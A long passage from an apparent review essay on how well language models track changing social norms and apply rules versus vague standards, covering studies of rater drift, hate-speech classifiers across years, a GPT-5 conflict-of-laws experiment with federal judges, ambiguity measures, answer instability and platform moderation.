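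Jacobi and Jaeger cover a longer period, comparing their 2023 ratings of how intrusive people find police techniques with the ratings Slobogin and Schumacher published in 1993. The two sets correlate at 0.77. The rating for searching bank records rose from 72 to 86 out of 100, although courts had denied those records protection throughout. Ten minutes of police questioning on a sidewalk was the only technique that people found significantly less intrusive than before, and its rating fell from 70 to 46. People may have absorbed court rulings that allow street stops, or become used to the stops, and the data can't separate these explanations. The general rise in ratings is less certain, because most participants in the older study were students.

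Technology may change privacy expectations more than rulings do. Jacobi and Jaeger's participants rated the intrusiveness of five newer techniques at about 75 on average, compared with about 69 for the 15 older ones. The gap depends partly on which techniques the researchers chose. If part of it reflects novelty, people could come to expect less privacy as a device becomes familiar, and a ruling based on their early reaction would outlast the expectation behind it.

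### How recent experience shifts a panel's answers

A panel's answers can also change without any change in society. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, blue dots gradually became rare, and they began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called not blue. Neither warning people about the change nor paying them to stay consistent prevented this.

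The same widening occurred with more complex concepts. When threatening faces became rare, people saw more neutral faces as threatening. When clearly unethical research proposals became rare, people acting as an ethics board rejected more of the ambiguous ones. The first dot experiment had only 21 participants, but all seven studies had results in the same direction.

Feedback can reverse the effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment with 51 people, with and without feedback on whether each answer was right. As blue dots became rarer, people widened the category when they got no feedback and narrowed it when they did.

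Narrowing causes problems when raters look for something rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the images showed one, the students missed 51% of the cancerous cells. They had no feedback during the main task, but they knew the proportion in advance, which may have had a similar effect to feedback. A majority vote among seven students increased the misses, because it amplifies whichever answer is more common. If seven independent raters each miss 60% of the cancerous cells, their majority will miss 71%.

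Whether a remark is offensive, unlike whether a cell is cancerous, has no answer independent of what the rater has just seen. Suppose researchers ask one panel to rate a random sample of a platform's posts in 2020 and another panel to do the same in 2026, after the platform has removed most slurs. The 2026 panel sees milder posts, so it may call more borderline remarks offensive, and the researchers may mistakenly report that the community standard has become stricter. They could largely avoid this mistake by showing both panels the same set of posts. The same effect may distort datasets with an unusually large share of offensive comments, since raters who see many slurs may not label milder insults offensive.

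Giving the panel feedback would not help, because it would teach raters the researchers' definition. Lyu and colleagues' participants drew the line between blue and purple in different places unless they received feedback, which led them to draw it in nearly the same place. On a community-standards question, feedback would remove the disagreement that the panel is supposed to measure.

The effect also varies with what people are judging. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite experiments that found it in judgments of women's body size but not men's. They also trained a very small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. The network favored the common category and found only 61% of the rare one's examples, the opposite of what Levari's participants did. This result may not apply to language models, which are far more complex. But a language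 model that judges each post in a new session has no memory of earlier posts, so it can't shift its standard in response to them. This makes its decisions more consistent than a tired moderator's, although they may come to differ from those of people who read the posts in sequence.

### How a model falls behind

A model's training data end at a cutoff date, so it can't know about later changes unless someone retrains it or supplies the information. Even a model with a recent cutoff learns from older text. *Time Machine GPT* (Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers often train models on undated text from many periods. If acceptance of some behavior rose steadily from 40% to 70% over twenty years, a model that learned equally from every year might estimate current acceptance at 55%.

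Much of the training data is recent web text, and developers then tune the model to follow their guidelines at the time. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) warn in *HALTT* that this can cause the opposite mistake. Models tend to treat words that are offensive today as if they had always been offensive. When the researchers used a model to help find words that had changed, they hid each word and showed the model only its dictionary definitions, so that it couldn't rely on how the word is seen today.

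Their final list contains 19 English words with both harmless and derogatory meanings. "Snowflake" still refers to the weather but is also a political insult, and "ratchet" is both a tool and an insult aimed at women. A filter that blocks "snowflake" will remove weather reports, and one that allows it will miss the insult. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) notes that fixed word lists produce both kinds of error as language changes. Reclaimed slurs create the reverse problem. A model that learned a word as an insult may penalize members of the targeted group who now use it among themselves.

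### Tests on posts from different years

Older hate-speech classifiers did worse on posts from outside the period of their training data. Franzese and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which scores fell by more than 10–15% on posts written long after that period.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 language models detect hateful Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags, and has a maximum of 1. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.76 on hateful posts from 2017 but only 0.60 on those from 2022. The researchers attribute such declines to models relying on older meanings of words.

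Most of GPT-4o's decline probably has a simpler cause. Another model in the test, FLAN-T5-small, scored zero on hateful posts in every year, apparently because it called every post non-hateful. A model that does this has an F1 on non-hateful posts of

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

where *p* is the share of posts that are non-hateful. FLAN-T5-small scored 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022, so *p* must have risen from about 50% to 71%. Combining these shares with GPT-4o's scores gives estimates of its error rates:

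| GPT-4o | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| F1 on non-hateful posts | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| *Estimated share of all posts that were hateful* | *50%* | *29%* |
| *Estimated share of hateful posts it caught* | *81%* | *81%* |
| *Estimated share of other posts it wrongly flagged* | *31%* | *36%* |

GPT-4o caught hateful posts equally often in 2017 and 2022. Its F1 fell mainly because hateful posts became rarer in the sample, so a larger share of the posts it flagged were false alarms. If its error rates had stayed at 2017 levels, the change in the mix of posts alone would have lowered its F1 to about 0.64, roughly four-fifths of the decline. The rest may reflect changes in language. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so all of these posts predate its cutoff.

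Di Bonaventura and colleagues' other experiment better isolates the effect of new vocabulary. They replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a new word or phrase of the same meaning, which should not have affected whether the sentence was hateful. GPT-4o changed its answer on 9.4% of the sentences, and six of the 20 models did so on more than 10%. Perspective API, a commercial tool built to detect toxic comments, changed its answer on only 2.9%. Some of these changes may be ordinary instability, since trivial edits to Reddit dilemmas changed 7.5% of models' verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study.

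Models that scored well on fixed tests did not tend to score well across years. Correlations between models' rankings on four standard hate-speech tests and on the dated Reddit posts ranged from −0.15 to −0.28. With only 20 models, none of these differs clearly from zero, but they make a strong positive relationship unlikely. A platform choosing a moderation model from a published leaderboard would therefore learn little about how the model handles change.

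### Placing an attitude in its year

If models knew how attitudes had changed, a user could get a current answer by naming the current year. Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *ChronoCulture*, using 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries. Each pair gives one country's answers to the same question in two years between 1985 and 2022. Six models, including GPT-5.4, estimated what percentage of people had chosen each answer in each year.

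Comparing only the most common answers would have hidden much of the change. In Bangladesh, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018, but "very bad" was the most common answer both times. The researchers therefore compared the full distributions of answers, using a measure of how far opinion moved along the scale.

The models often estimated one of the two years well but seldom distinguished between them. When opinion had moved noticeably, both of a model's estimates were closer to the same year's results in 80% to 87% of pairs, and each estimate was closer to its own year's results in only 9% to 15%. The models usually got the direction of large changes right but understated their size. They got the direction right 82% to 94% of the time on family life, but only about half the time on democracy and social inequality.

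Naming the year in the prompt hardly helped. It improved 20% to 44% of estimates, depending on the model, and made a similar share worse. It did help on average when opinion had changed very strongly and the prompt named the older year. Users can't assume that an undated answer is current, because when the prompt named no year, the newest survey was the closest match in only 46% to 48% of cases. This doesn't prove that models favor the past, since a random choice among three surveys would match the newest only a third of the time.

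Past standards sometimes matter too, such as when a court in 2026 judges whether a company acted reasonably in 2005. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of whether models can answer as a writer from a particular period would, warns that casual users may be misled when they ask what people in the past thought. Saha and colleagues' evidence suggests that a lawyer who asked about 2005 would often get much the same answer as one who asked about today. Drinkall and colleagues offer a partial solution: a series of models, each trained only on text written before a given date, which keeps later attitudes out of the training data.

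### Ways to keep up

No study appears to have compared the main remedies on the same cases, but the evidence for each differs considerably.

New panels have the best support because they measure the change directly, but they need to be large. Comparing two random samples of 1,000 people can reliably detect a change of about 6 percentage points when opinion is fairly evenly divided. With 100 people in each sample, the change must be about 20 points. A small annual panel would therefore miss most of the changes in Gallup's data, though it might detect that a word had become a slur. The sudden fall in acceptance of birth control is a reason to keep checking even standards that have been stable for years.

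Written policy updates are quick, and the etiquette test described earlier suggests that models apply a norm much better when someone has spelled it out. An update can include the fact that "gammon" is now an insult in Britain, but only if its writer already knows this.

Retrieval means finding relevant documents, such as recent surveys or rated examples, and adding them to the prompt. The closest evidence is from Tamber and colleagues, whose model judges agreed more closely with careful labels about privacy leaks when given people's annotations of a similar message. That study didn't involve change over time. Retrieved examples could also be out of date, so they would need dates.

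Retraining has had mixed results. In *Hatevolution*, a family of models updated with newer social media posts gave steadier results across years than the other models, but its overall score was among the lowest. Four versions of another model were trained on successive rounds of examples that people had written to fool it. The three later versions, trained on more of these examples, scored lower on the dated Reddit posts than the earliest one, so more training data did not help when it did not resemble what people actually post.

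A cheaper option is to correct the model's estimates without retraining it. Epping and colleagues asked raters for probabilities and adjusted them with a formula fitted to cases with known answers:

log-odds of corrected estimate = *a* + *b* × log-odds of original estimate

The correction substantially reduced errors, and computer vision models trained on the corrected labels improved too. A researcher could fit *a* and *b* to a new panel's answers on a few dozen questions and apply them to a model's estimates on all the others. This might work well if people had become stricter about everything, but it would fail if their attitudes had shifted in different directions, as they did between 2001 and 2025, when people became more accepting of gay relations and less accepting of medical testing on animals.

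### Whether models could change the standards they report

People who ask a chatbot whether something is acceptable may adopt its answer, and some of them will later serve on juries and survey panels. Suppose acceptance of a behavior would rise by *d* points a year without any influence from models. If the public gives the models' answer *m* a weight of *w* each year, then next year's acceptance is

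*x*(next year) = (1 − *w*)(*x* + *d*) + *w* × *m*

If the models' answer never changes, acceptance can't rise more than (1 − *w*)*d*/*w* points above it. With *d* at 1.5 points and *w* at 10%, that limit is 13.5 points, so even models with only slight influence could eventually stop the standard from moving. With *w* at 1%, the limit is nearly 150 points, which has no effect because acceptance can't exceed 100%. If developers instead updated the models every year to match current opinion, a *w* of 10% would only slow the rise from 1.5 points a year to 1.35. Out-of-date models are therefore a greater risk to changing standards than influential models that are regularly updated.

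Nobody knows the real value of *w*. Experiments show that learning what others think, or talking with an affirming chatbot, can change people's answers immediately. The *Riley* surveys show that such changes can disappear within a year, even after front-page news. But most people heard about *Riley* briefly, if at all, whereas a regular user might get the same kind of advice from a chatbot every week.

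Models could also make societies more alike. Eriksson and colleagues found that models' estimates of everyday norms varied less than half as much between countries as survey averages did. If people in many countries adopted those estimates, their norms would converge, and the models would then appear to have become more accurate.

Researchers could test for this with a version of the *Riley* design. They would survey people about a set of norms, randomly give some of them regular access to a chatbot, and repeat the survey a year or two later. If the chatbot users' answers had moved toward the model's estimates and stayed there, agreement between models and panels would no longer be good evidence that models understand the public.

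## Experiments that compare rules with standards

A precise rule should be easier for people and models to apply consistently than a vague standard. Several older models fit this pattern. Some newer models have applied a standard with no variation, but a model can do this by always choosing the same one of several possible readings.

### What rules and standards cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives the best-known economic account of the choice between rules and standards. Rules typically take more work to write, because lawmakers must settle their content in advance. Standards take more work to use, both for people deciding how to act and for those who later judge their conduct. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

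Kaplow separates this question from how detailed a law is. A rule can be a single speed limit or a long table of limits for different roads and weather. Simple rules often forbid harmless conduct (overinclusion) or miss harmful conduct (underinclusion). A more detailed rule can fix some of these problems, but it takes more work to write.

Suppose a rule costs *R* more to write than a standard but saves *s* on each decision. The rule pays for itself once the number of decisions exceeds

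*R* / *s*

If a rule costs $50,000 more to draft than a standard, and each decision under the rule saves $500 of a judge's time, the rule recovers its extra cost after 100 decisions. If a model makes the decisions and the rule saves only five cents each time, that takes a million decisions. Cheap model judges therefore strengthen the case for standards, as long as their decisions are good enough. But this calculation omits the people who have to predict those decisions. They could ask the same model in advance, but that would help only if the model later gave the court the same answer.

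According to Sheppard (2021), in *The Reasonableness Machine*, standards may also suit machines because their open wording allows several readings, some of which are easy to compute, such as treating reasonable care as average care. A government that adopted such a reading might not appear to have changed the law, whereas replacing a rule that is hard for machines to apply would look like a repeal. The danger is that officials would choose a reading for convenience and in effect turn the standard into a rule that no legislature had voted for.

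### An invented example

Sheppard imagines a law that fines landowners $400 if they don't clear snow from the public sidewalk after a snowfall. The law is too harsh on an owner when the snow stops at two in the morning, and perhaps too lenient on a busy street, where an owner can let pedestrians trample the snow away.

Suppose a city is choosing between a rule that owners must clear snow within four hours and a standard that they must clear it within a reasonable time. A model will decide 100 cases, and residents agree in every case on whether the owner deserves a fine. The rule, correctly applied, gives the wrong result in 15 cases, for example because the snow stopped overnight or because four hours was too long outside a hospital. The model applies the rule as written on 99% of runs. Under the standard, it gives the right answer in each case on 90% of runs. These figures are invented.

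| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs give the same answer | 98% | 82% |
| Wrong results per 100 cases, one run each | 15.7 | 10 |
| Wrong results per 100 cases, majority of three runs | 15.0 | 2.8 |

The rule produces more repeatable results than the standard but also more wrong ones, so a researcher who measured only repeatability would prefer it. Taking the majority of three runs removes most of the random errors under the standard, but it can't correct the errors that occur when a rule doesn't fit the case.

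The comparison could easily favor the rule instead. If the model's accuracy under the standard fell below about 84%, the rule would give fewer wrong results even with single runs. If the model got the same ten cases wrong every time, the standard would look perfectly repeatable, but extra runs would not correct the errors. Owners also know their exact deadline under the rule, an advantage the table omits.

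### GPT-5 and 61 federal judges

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared a rule with a standard using an experiment that the legal scholars Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had run with 61 U.S. federal judges. In the fictional case, a woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving. A court has valued her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. She can recover all of it under Nebraska law but only $250,000 under Kansas law, and the judge must decide which state's law applies.

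In some versions the court sits in Wyoming, where a rule requires it to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In others it sits in South Dakota, where a standard requires the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both friends lived at the time. The accident always happened in one of two states while the friends lived in the other. Klerman and Spamann varied which state was which and which friend seemed more sympathetic, making eight conditions. GPT-5 decided each one 25 times.

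| Legally correct decisions | Judges | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming rule | 10 of 13 (77%) | 100 of 100 |
| South Dakota standard | 22 of 48 (46%) | 100 of 100 |
| *Total* | *32 of 61 (52%)* | *200 of 200* |

The judges did better under the rule, but only 13 of them received it, and the difference is not statistically significant in a direct comparison. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 clearly favored the sympathetic party.

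GPT-5's perfect score does not show that it handles standards as well as rules, because the materials pointed to an answer under this standard. They included two South Dakota Supreme Court decisions that had applied the law of the parties' shared home state, and a legal commentary that recommended doing so in cases like this one. Klerman and Spamann themselves said one might see the standard as having turned into a rule. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard allowed only one outcome. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, car rental and medical treatment all took place there, which may have been a legitimate use of discretion. A jury deciding whether someone drove reasonably in fog usually has no precedent as close as the South Dakota decisions.

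The design also confounds the form of the law with its content. The rule always pointed to the law of the place of the accident, and the standard always pointed to the law of the shared home state. Someone who believed that the home state's law should apply would therefore appear to follow the standard every time and the rule never. GPT-4.1's results fit this pattern, with the model following the standard in 100% of runs and the rule in none. A cleaner experiment would compare the South Dakota standard with a rule that also pointed to the shared home.

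Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, but Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the law in 92% of runs, GPT-4o in 90% and Llama 4 Maverick in 75%. These last three followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard. All 21 of GPT-4o's errors occurred under the standard, and each time it chose the law that gave the plaintiff full compensation. In 12 of them, it looked at where the friends lived after the accident instead of when it happened, as did nine of the 17 judges who reached the same wrong answer. Seven of GPT-4o's opinions mentioned that the Nebraska law had no cap, while none of the 17 judges' opinions did. The standard seems to have allowed GPT-4o to act on a preference about the outcome, and it may have allowed the judges to do the same.

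### A rule's text and its purpose

Even a bright-line rule needs some judgment when its text and its purpose conflict. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested how models handle such conflicts. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs so that noisy pets won't disturb customers.

| Who comes in | Breaks the text? | Defeats the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
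| A woman with a noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| A disabled man with a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| A woman with a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| A man with a friend and no animal | No | No |

In the first experiment, 115 people and four models rated on a seven-point scale whether the person in each story had broken the rule. Half of the stories were already online, and half were written after the models' training data ended. The rule's text and its purpose both affected the ratings that people and every model gave, including for the new stories, so the models were not simply repeating published results. People gave the text slightly less weight in the new stories than in the old ones, which nobody had predicted, and all four models changed in the same direction.

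A second experiment used four newer, cheaper models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku. Nunes and colleagues varied the instructions and reversed the rating scale, and the models' average ratings still correlated with people's at 0.78 or higher, with a median of 0.91. Because half of the cases are easy, a model can reach a high correlation while getting the hard ones wrong. Suppose people's average ratings for the four restaurant cases are 7, 5, 3 and 1, and a model's are 7, 3, 5 and 1. The model gets both hard cases backwards, but the correlation is still 0.8. On average, the newer models did not make this mistake. Like people, they gave more weight to the text than to the purpose.

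As in many of the earlier studies, the models' answers varied less than people's. In the first experiment, the typical standard deviation was 1.16 points for people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the models, even though the researchers had chosen each model's temperature to match the human spread as closely as possible. Raising the models' reasoning settings changed little, although Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-oss then gave somewhat more weight to purpose.

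Models therefore don't apply a rule based only on its wording, at least when they know its purpose. This can prevent some of the bad results of overinclusive rules, such as turning away a service dog. But if a company writes a bright-line rule to make decisions uniform, a model may still treat it partly as a standard.

### Disagreement over written principles

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how often models disagree about what a written rule requires. They adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. The researchers call them all rules, but many are standards in the sense used here, such as a requirement that a response show "caution and conservative judgment". Five open models judged whether chatbot responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule.

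For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one that requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations. These figures make disagreement look common partly because they count a conversation even if only one model dissents. If each of five models independently departed from the usual answer 13% of the time, they would fail to agree unanimously in half of the conversations.

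He and colleagues also measured disagreement by its entropy:

*D* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of judges who think the response complies. *D* is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they split evenly.

The researchers then rewrote five of the rules that caused the most disagreement. They had one model, Qwen2.5-32B, judge responses using 12 methods of interpretation borrowed from law, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. Another model proposed small wording changes to bring the 12 readings closer together. The table gives the average entropy over 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

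| Original requirement | Rewritten requirement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, family and property rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
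| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

An entropy of 0.413 would result if one of the 12 readings of every conversation differed from the other 11. After the rewriting, the entropy for that rule was equivalent to one differing reading in about 8% of conversations.

Part of the improvement probably came from weakening the requirement. A pasta recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so whether it meets the original requirement depends on the reader's interpretation. It meets the rewritten version on almost any reading because it clearly doesn't promote torture. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected changes saw no substantial shift in meaning, but the rewritten version would not serve a company that wanted its chatbot to speak out against torture.

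The last two rewrites are hardly more precise than the originals, yet disagreement almost disappeared. This may reflect how Qwen reads the word "prioritize" more than how clear the new wording would be to people. The 12 interpreters were one model with 12 sets of instructions. He and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't ensure that a rewritten rule does what its author intended.

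The researchers tested fixed methods of interpretation on the five original judge models, using the five rules those models disagreed about most. Disagreement was highest, or close to it, when the models received no method, but the benefit of having one varied considerably by rule. Almost any method reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, while only a few reduced it for the rule about "humanity's benefit". Courts similarly try to narrow disagreement about statutes by following accepted principles of interpretation.

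### What models do when the text gives no answer

Models can also agree with one another when the text leaves a question open and human experts disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar exam. All of them used the official grading regulation, which sets score ranges based on whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is.

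On two of the three questions, the examiners agreed with each other as closely as a core group of three models did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 for both groups. On the third question, some essays reached the correct conclusion without naming the decisive section of the code, and the regulation doesn't specify how to grade such essays. One examiner gave them 1 or 2 points out of 10, while the other two gave them 6 to 8. Of the 26 models, 22 scored them in or near the higher range, three scored them between the two ranges, and one scored them near the lower range but not always within it. Over all 15 essays, alpha was 0.77 for the three core models and 0.36 for the examiners.

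This classification of the models depends on three essays, and only one examiner held the minority view, so the study can't show how Thai examiners in general would divide. But it does show that agreement between models can be misleading when a provision is vague. Someone who consulted several models about these essays would have found near-consensus and might never have learned that a qualified examiner would fail the essays. Choosing a model judge by its agreement with the average examiner would make the problem worse, because it would favor models that share the majority view.

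### Measuring how ambiguous a text is

He and colleagues compared models with one another, which leaves open whether their disagreement predicts disagreement between people. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this with a measure called DELTA. Each rater considers a policy and a concrete case, and answers whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. The two answers combine into a number *x*, which is 1 for permitted, 0 for prohibited and 0.5 if the rater answers yes to both or no to both. If x̄ is the average over all raters, the policy's score is

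DELTA = the average over all cases of 4x̄(1 − x̄)

The score runs from 0, when everyone agrees about every case, to 1. If six of ten raters say that a policy permits a case and four say that the policy prohibits it, the score for that case is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.96. If the raters split nine to one, the score is 0.36.

A case can score 1 in two ways. Five raters may be sure that the policy permits it and five sure that it prohibits it, or all ten may be unable to tell. Dong and colleagues separate these sources of ambiguity mathematically:

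4x̄(1 − x̄) = the average of 4*x*(1 − *x*) + 4 × the variance of *x*

The first term measures how undecided individual raters are, and the second measures how much they disagree with each other. The distinction could help someone drafting a policy, because adding a sentence may be enough to help readers who are unsure what the policy means, but the drafter may have to tell readers who are confident in opposite answers which one is right.

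To test whether models could replace the human raters, the researchers wrote 20 policies on campus speech, ranging from vague promises of a welcoming environment to wording modeled on the legal test for incitement. They paired these with 20 real controversies. Thirty Americans, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, rated each policy, as did raters simulated by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The human and simulated rankings of the policies had a moderate correlation of 0.48, though with only 20 policies the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.75. The simulated raters can help a drafter find unclear passages, but they can't show that a policy is clear to people.

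Models did worse when Dong and colleagues asked them directly how ambiguous each policy was. A model asked about a whole policy has to come up with cases and estimate how much people would disagree about them, whereas DELTA supplies the cases. Dillion and colleagues asked about specific scenarios, which may explain why they found that asking a model how people's moral ratings would vary works better than collecting its own repeated answers.

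Some evidence suggests that clarity scores can also predict real disputes. Dong and colleagues cite a study by Hall and Paschal of prediction markets, where people bet on events and sometimes disagree about whether the terms of a bet have been met. A model scored the contracts for clarity using a checklist written for that purpose. Given one contract that later led to a dispute and one that did not, the scores would correctly identify the disputed one about 75% of the time.

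### Repeated questions and reworded questions

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested whether models answer hard legal questions the same way each time. They summarized 500 federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one, changed the names, and asked each model 20 times who should win. They set the temperature to 0 to keep the answers as uniform as possible. Claude 3.5 still picked each side at least once in 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o in 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, whose temperature users can't change, did so in 28% of a set of 50 cases.

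A user would see the answer change less often than these percentages suggest, because a case counted as unstable if even one of its 20 answers differed. If a model gave its usual answer to a case 97% of the time, that case would still have a 46% chance of counting as unstable. Many of GPT-4o's and Gemini's unstable cases were only slightly unstable.

One case that divided all three models' answers was about whether a limit on commercial speech was more extensive than necessary. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis. The models had weighed the arguments differently, which is easy to do under a standard like this one. But every case in the study was hard, and nobody separated the cases governed by rules from those governed by standards, so the results don't show that standards cause more instability than rules do. The models' answers matched the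 court's decision only 46% to 54% of the time, close to chance.

Small changes in wording can also change a model's answer. Purushothama and colleagues used 138 insurance disputes on which more than 1,300 people had already given their views. They asked 14 open models and GPT-4 about each dispute in nine ways, for example ending the question with "yes or no" or "no or yes". These changes could produce very different conclusions. They also describe two earlier studies with similar results. Choi used 2,000 rewordings of each of five questions about contracts, and Waldon and colleagues used two scenarios to show how easily someone could steer a model's answer. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party to a lawsuit could exploit this by choosing the wording that favors its side.

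Making a model more repeatable can make it more sensitive to wording. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) distinguishes consistency across repeated runs from consistency across wordings, and finds that a model judge can gain one while losing the other. Suppose a model answers either "covered" or "not covered" to an insurance question, and answers "covered" on 60% of runs with one wording and 40% with another. If it were changed to always give its more common answer to each wording, it would be perfectly repeatable, but the gap between the wordings would grow from 20 percentage points to 100.

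| | Ordinary temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording, two runs agree | 52% | 100% |
| Different wordings, two runs agree | 48% | 0% |

At temperature 0, the model always gives whichever answer is more likely, so its answer depends only on how the question is worded. A court that tested the model by repeating one question would get the same answer every time and wrongly conclude that the model was perfectly reliable.

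Newer models appear more stable in some settings. GPT-5 never changed its answer within any of the eight conditions in the car accident case, even though its temperature was fixed at 1. It still followed the law in every run when Posner and Saran told it in the instructions that it was taking part in an experiment. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), 12 model judges repeated their judgments five times at temperature 0, and agreement between runs was never below 95.5%. Nunes and colleagues found that changes to the instructions affected newer models' ratings but did not remove the influence of text and purpose.

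But van Nuenen and Sachdeva's 2026 study of reworded Reddit dilemmas showed that the problem persists. Nobody appears to have given current models the 500 split appeals, which would test them better than a case with a leading precedent.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have given models the same cases in three forms: with a plain question, with a reasonable-person test and with a detailed rule. Purushothama and colleagues used the phrase "ordinary speakers of English" in all nine of their question formats, so their results can't show what effect the phrase has. Tobia's surveys suggest that legal framing affects how people answer, but it might not affect models in the same way.

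The closest evidence comes from the etiquette test described earlier, in which small models did much better when given the specific rule than when given only the name of the country. However, the researchers were testing knowledge of that same etiquette, so stating the rule came close to giving the model the answer. The result therefore may not show how much a real rule would help, since a real rule has to cover cases that its author did not foresee.

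A direct test would be inexpensive. In the snow example, a model could decide in separate sessions whether an owner was careless, whether a reasonable person would have cleared the snow sooner, and whether the owner broke the four-hour rule. Researchers would repeat and reword each question, and ask separate human panels the same three questions. If the first two questions produced the same answers from models but not from people, the "reasonable person" wording would be affecting people's judgments but not models'. The panels should also say which owners deserve a fine. Without those judgments, the study would almost certainly find the four-hour rule the most consistent, but it couldn't identify the owners the rule treats unfairly.

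## Use by platforms and courts

Platforms and courts already use language models for questions like these. Platforms use them to apply their written policies to posts. A few judges have asked chatbots how ordinary people understand a word or what everyone knows, and have published the answers, but those answers did not decide any of the three cases described below.

### Moderating with a written policy

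A platform that moderates with a language model puts its policy and the post into the prompt and asks which part of the policy, if any, the post breaks. To change the policy, it edits a document, whereas older classifiers usually need many newly labeled examples. The platform can act automatically on clear answers and send uncertain cases and appeals to people.

OpenAI described its version of this method in 2023. Its policy experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same examples using only the written policy. When the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasoning, look for ambiguities in the policy and rewrite it. Repeating this gradually turns a standard into something closer to a rule. But the model's labels are judged against those of the company's experts, who may disagree with ordinary users, as the safety experts in the DICES data often disagreed with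 raters. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that apply whatever policy the user supplies.

Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers may catch fewer mistakes than it seems. Suppose a platform treats a case as uncertain only if the model's answer changes between runs. If six in ten people find a remark offensive and the model labels it offensive every time, the platform won't send it to a reviewer.

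Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in January 2025 that it had started using language models for a second opinion on some posts before acting against them. It also estimated that one or two in ten of its recent removals may have been mistakes. That estimate covers Meta's whole moderation system, so it doesn't measure the language models' accuracy.

Appeal results are even harder to interpret, because people choose whether to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly. If users appeal half of the wrongful removals and a tenth of the others, reviewers will receive 75 justified appeals and 85 unjustified ones. If they decide every appeal correctly, they will reverse 47% of the removals they review, although only 15% of all removals were wrong. These appeals also provide no information about posts that the platform should have removed but left up.

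Automation can also repeat a single misjudgment many times. In 2022 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, reported on a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. Meta had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of banned images, and its software automatically removed matching posts. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board. The software only matched images, but a language model that always gives the same wrong answer would cause the same problem.

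### The rules of particular communities

In *Watch Your Language* (2023), Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 Reddit communities and compared its decisions on comments with those of the communities' moderators. In the median community, the model made the same decision as the moderators 64% of the time. The median precision, the share of comments flagged by the model that moderators had also removed, was 83%.

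Precision depends heavily on how many comments break a rule. Suppose a model catches 35% of rule-breaking comments and wrongly flags 7% of the others. If half of all comments break a rule, it will have an accuracy of 64% and a precision of 83%, the same as the two medians. On a forum where few comments do, its precision will be much lower:

| Per 10,000 comments | Half break a rule | 5% break a rule |
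|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking comments flagged | 1,750 | 175 |
| Other comments flagged | 350 | 665 |
| *Precision* | *83%* | *21%* |

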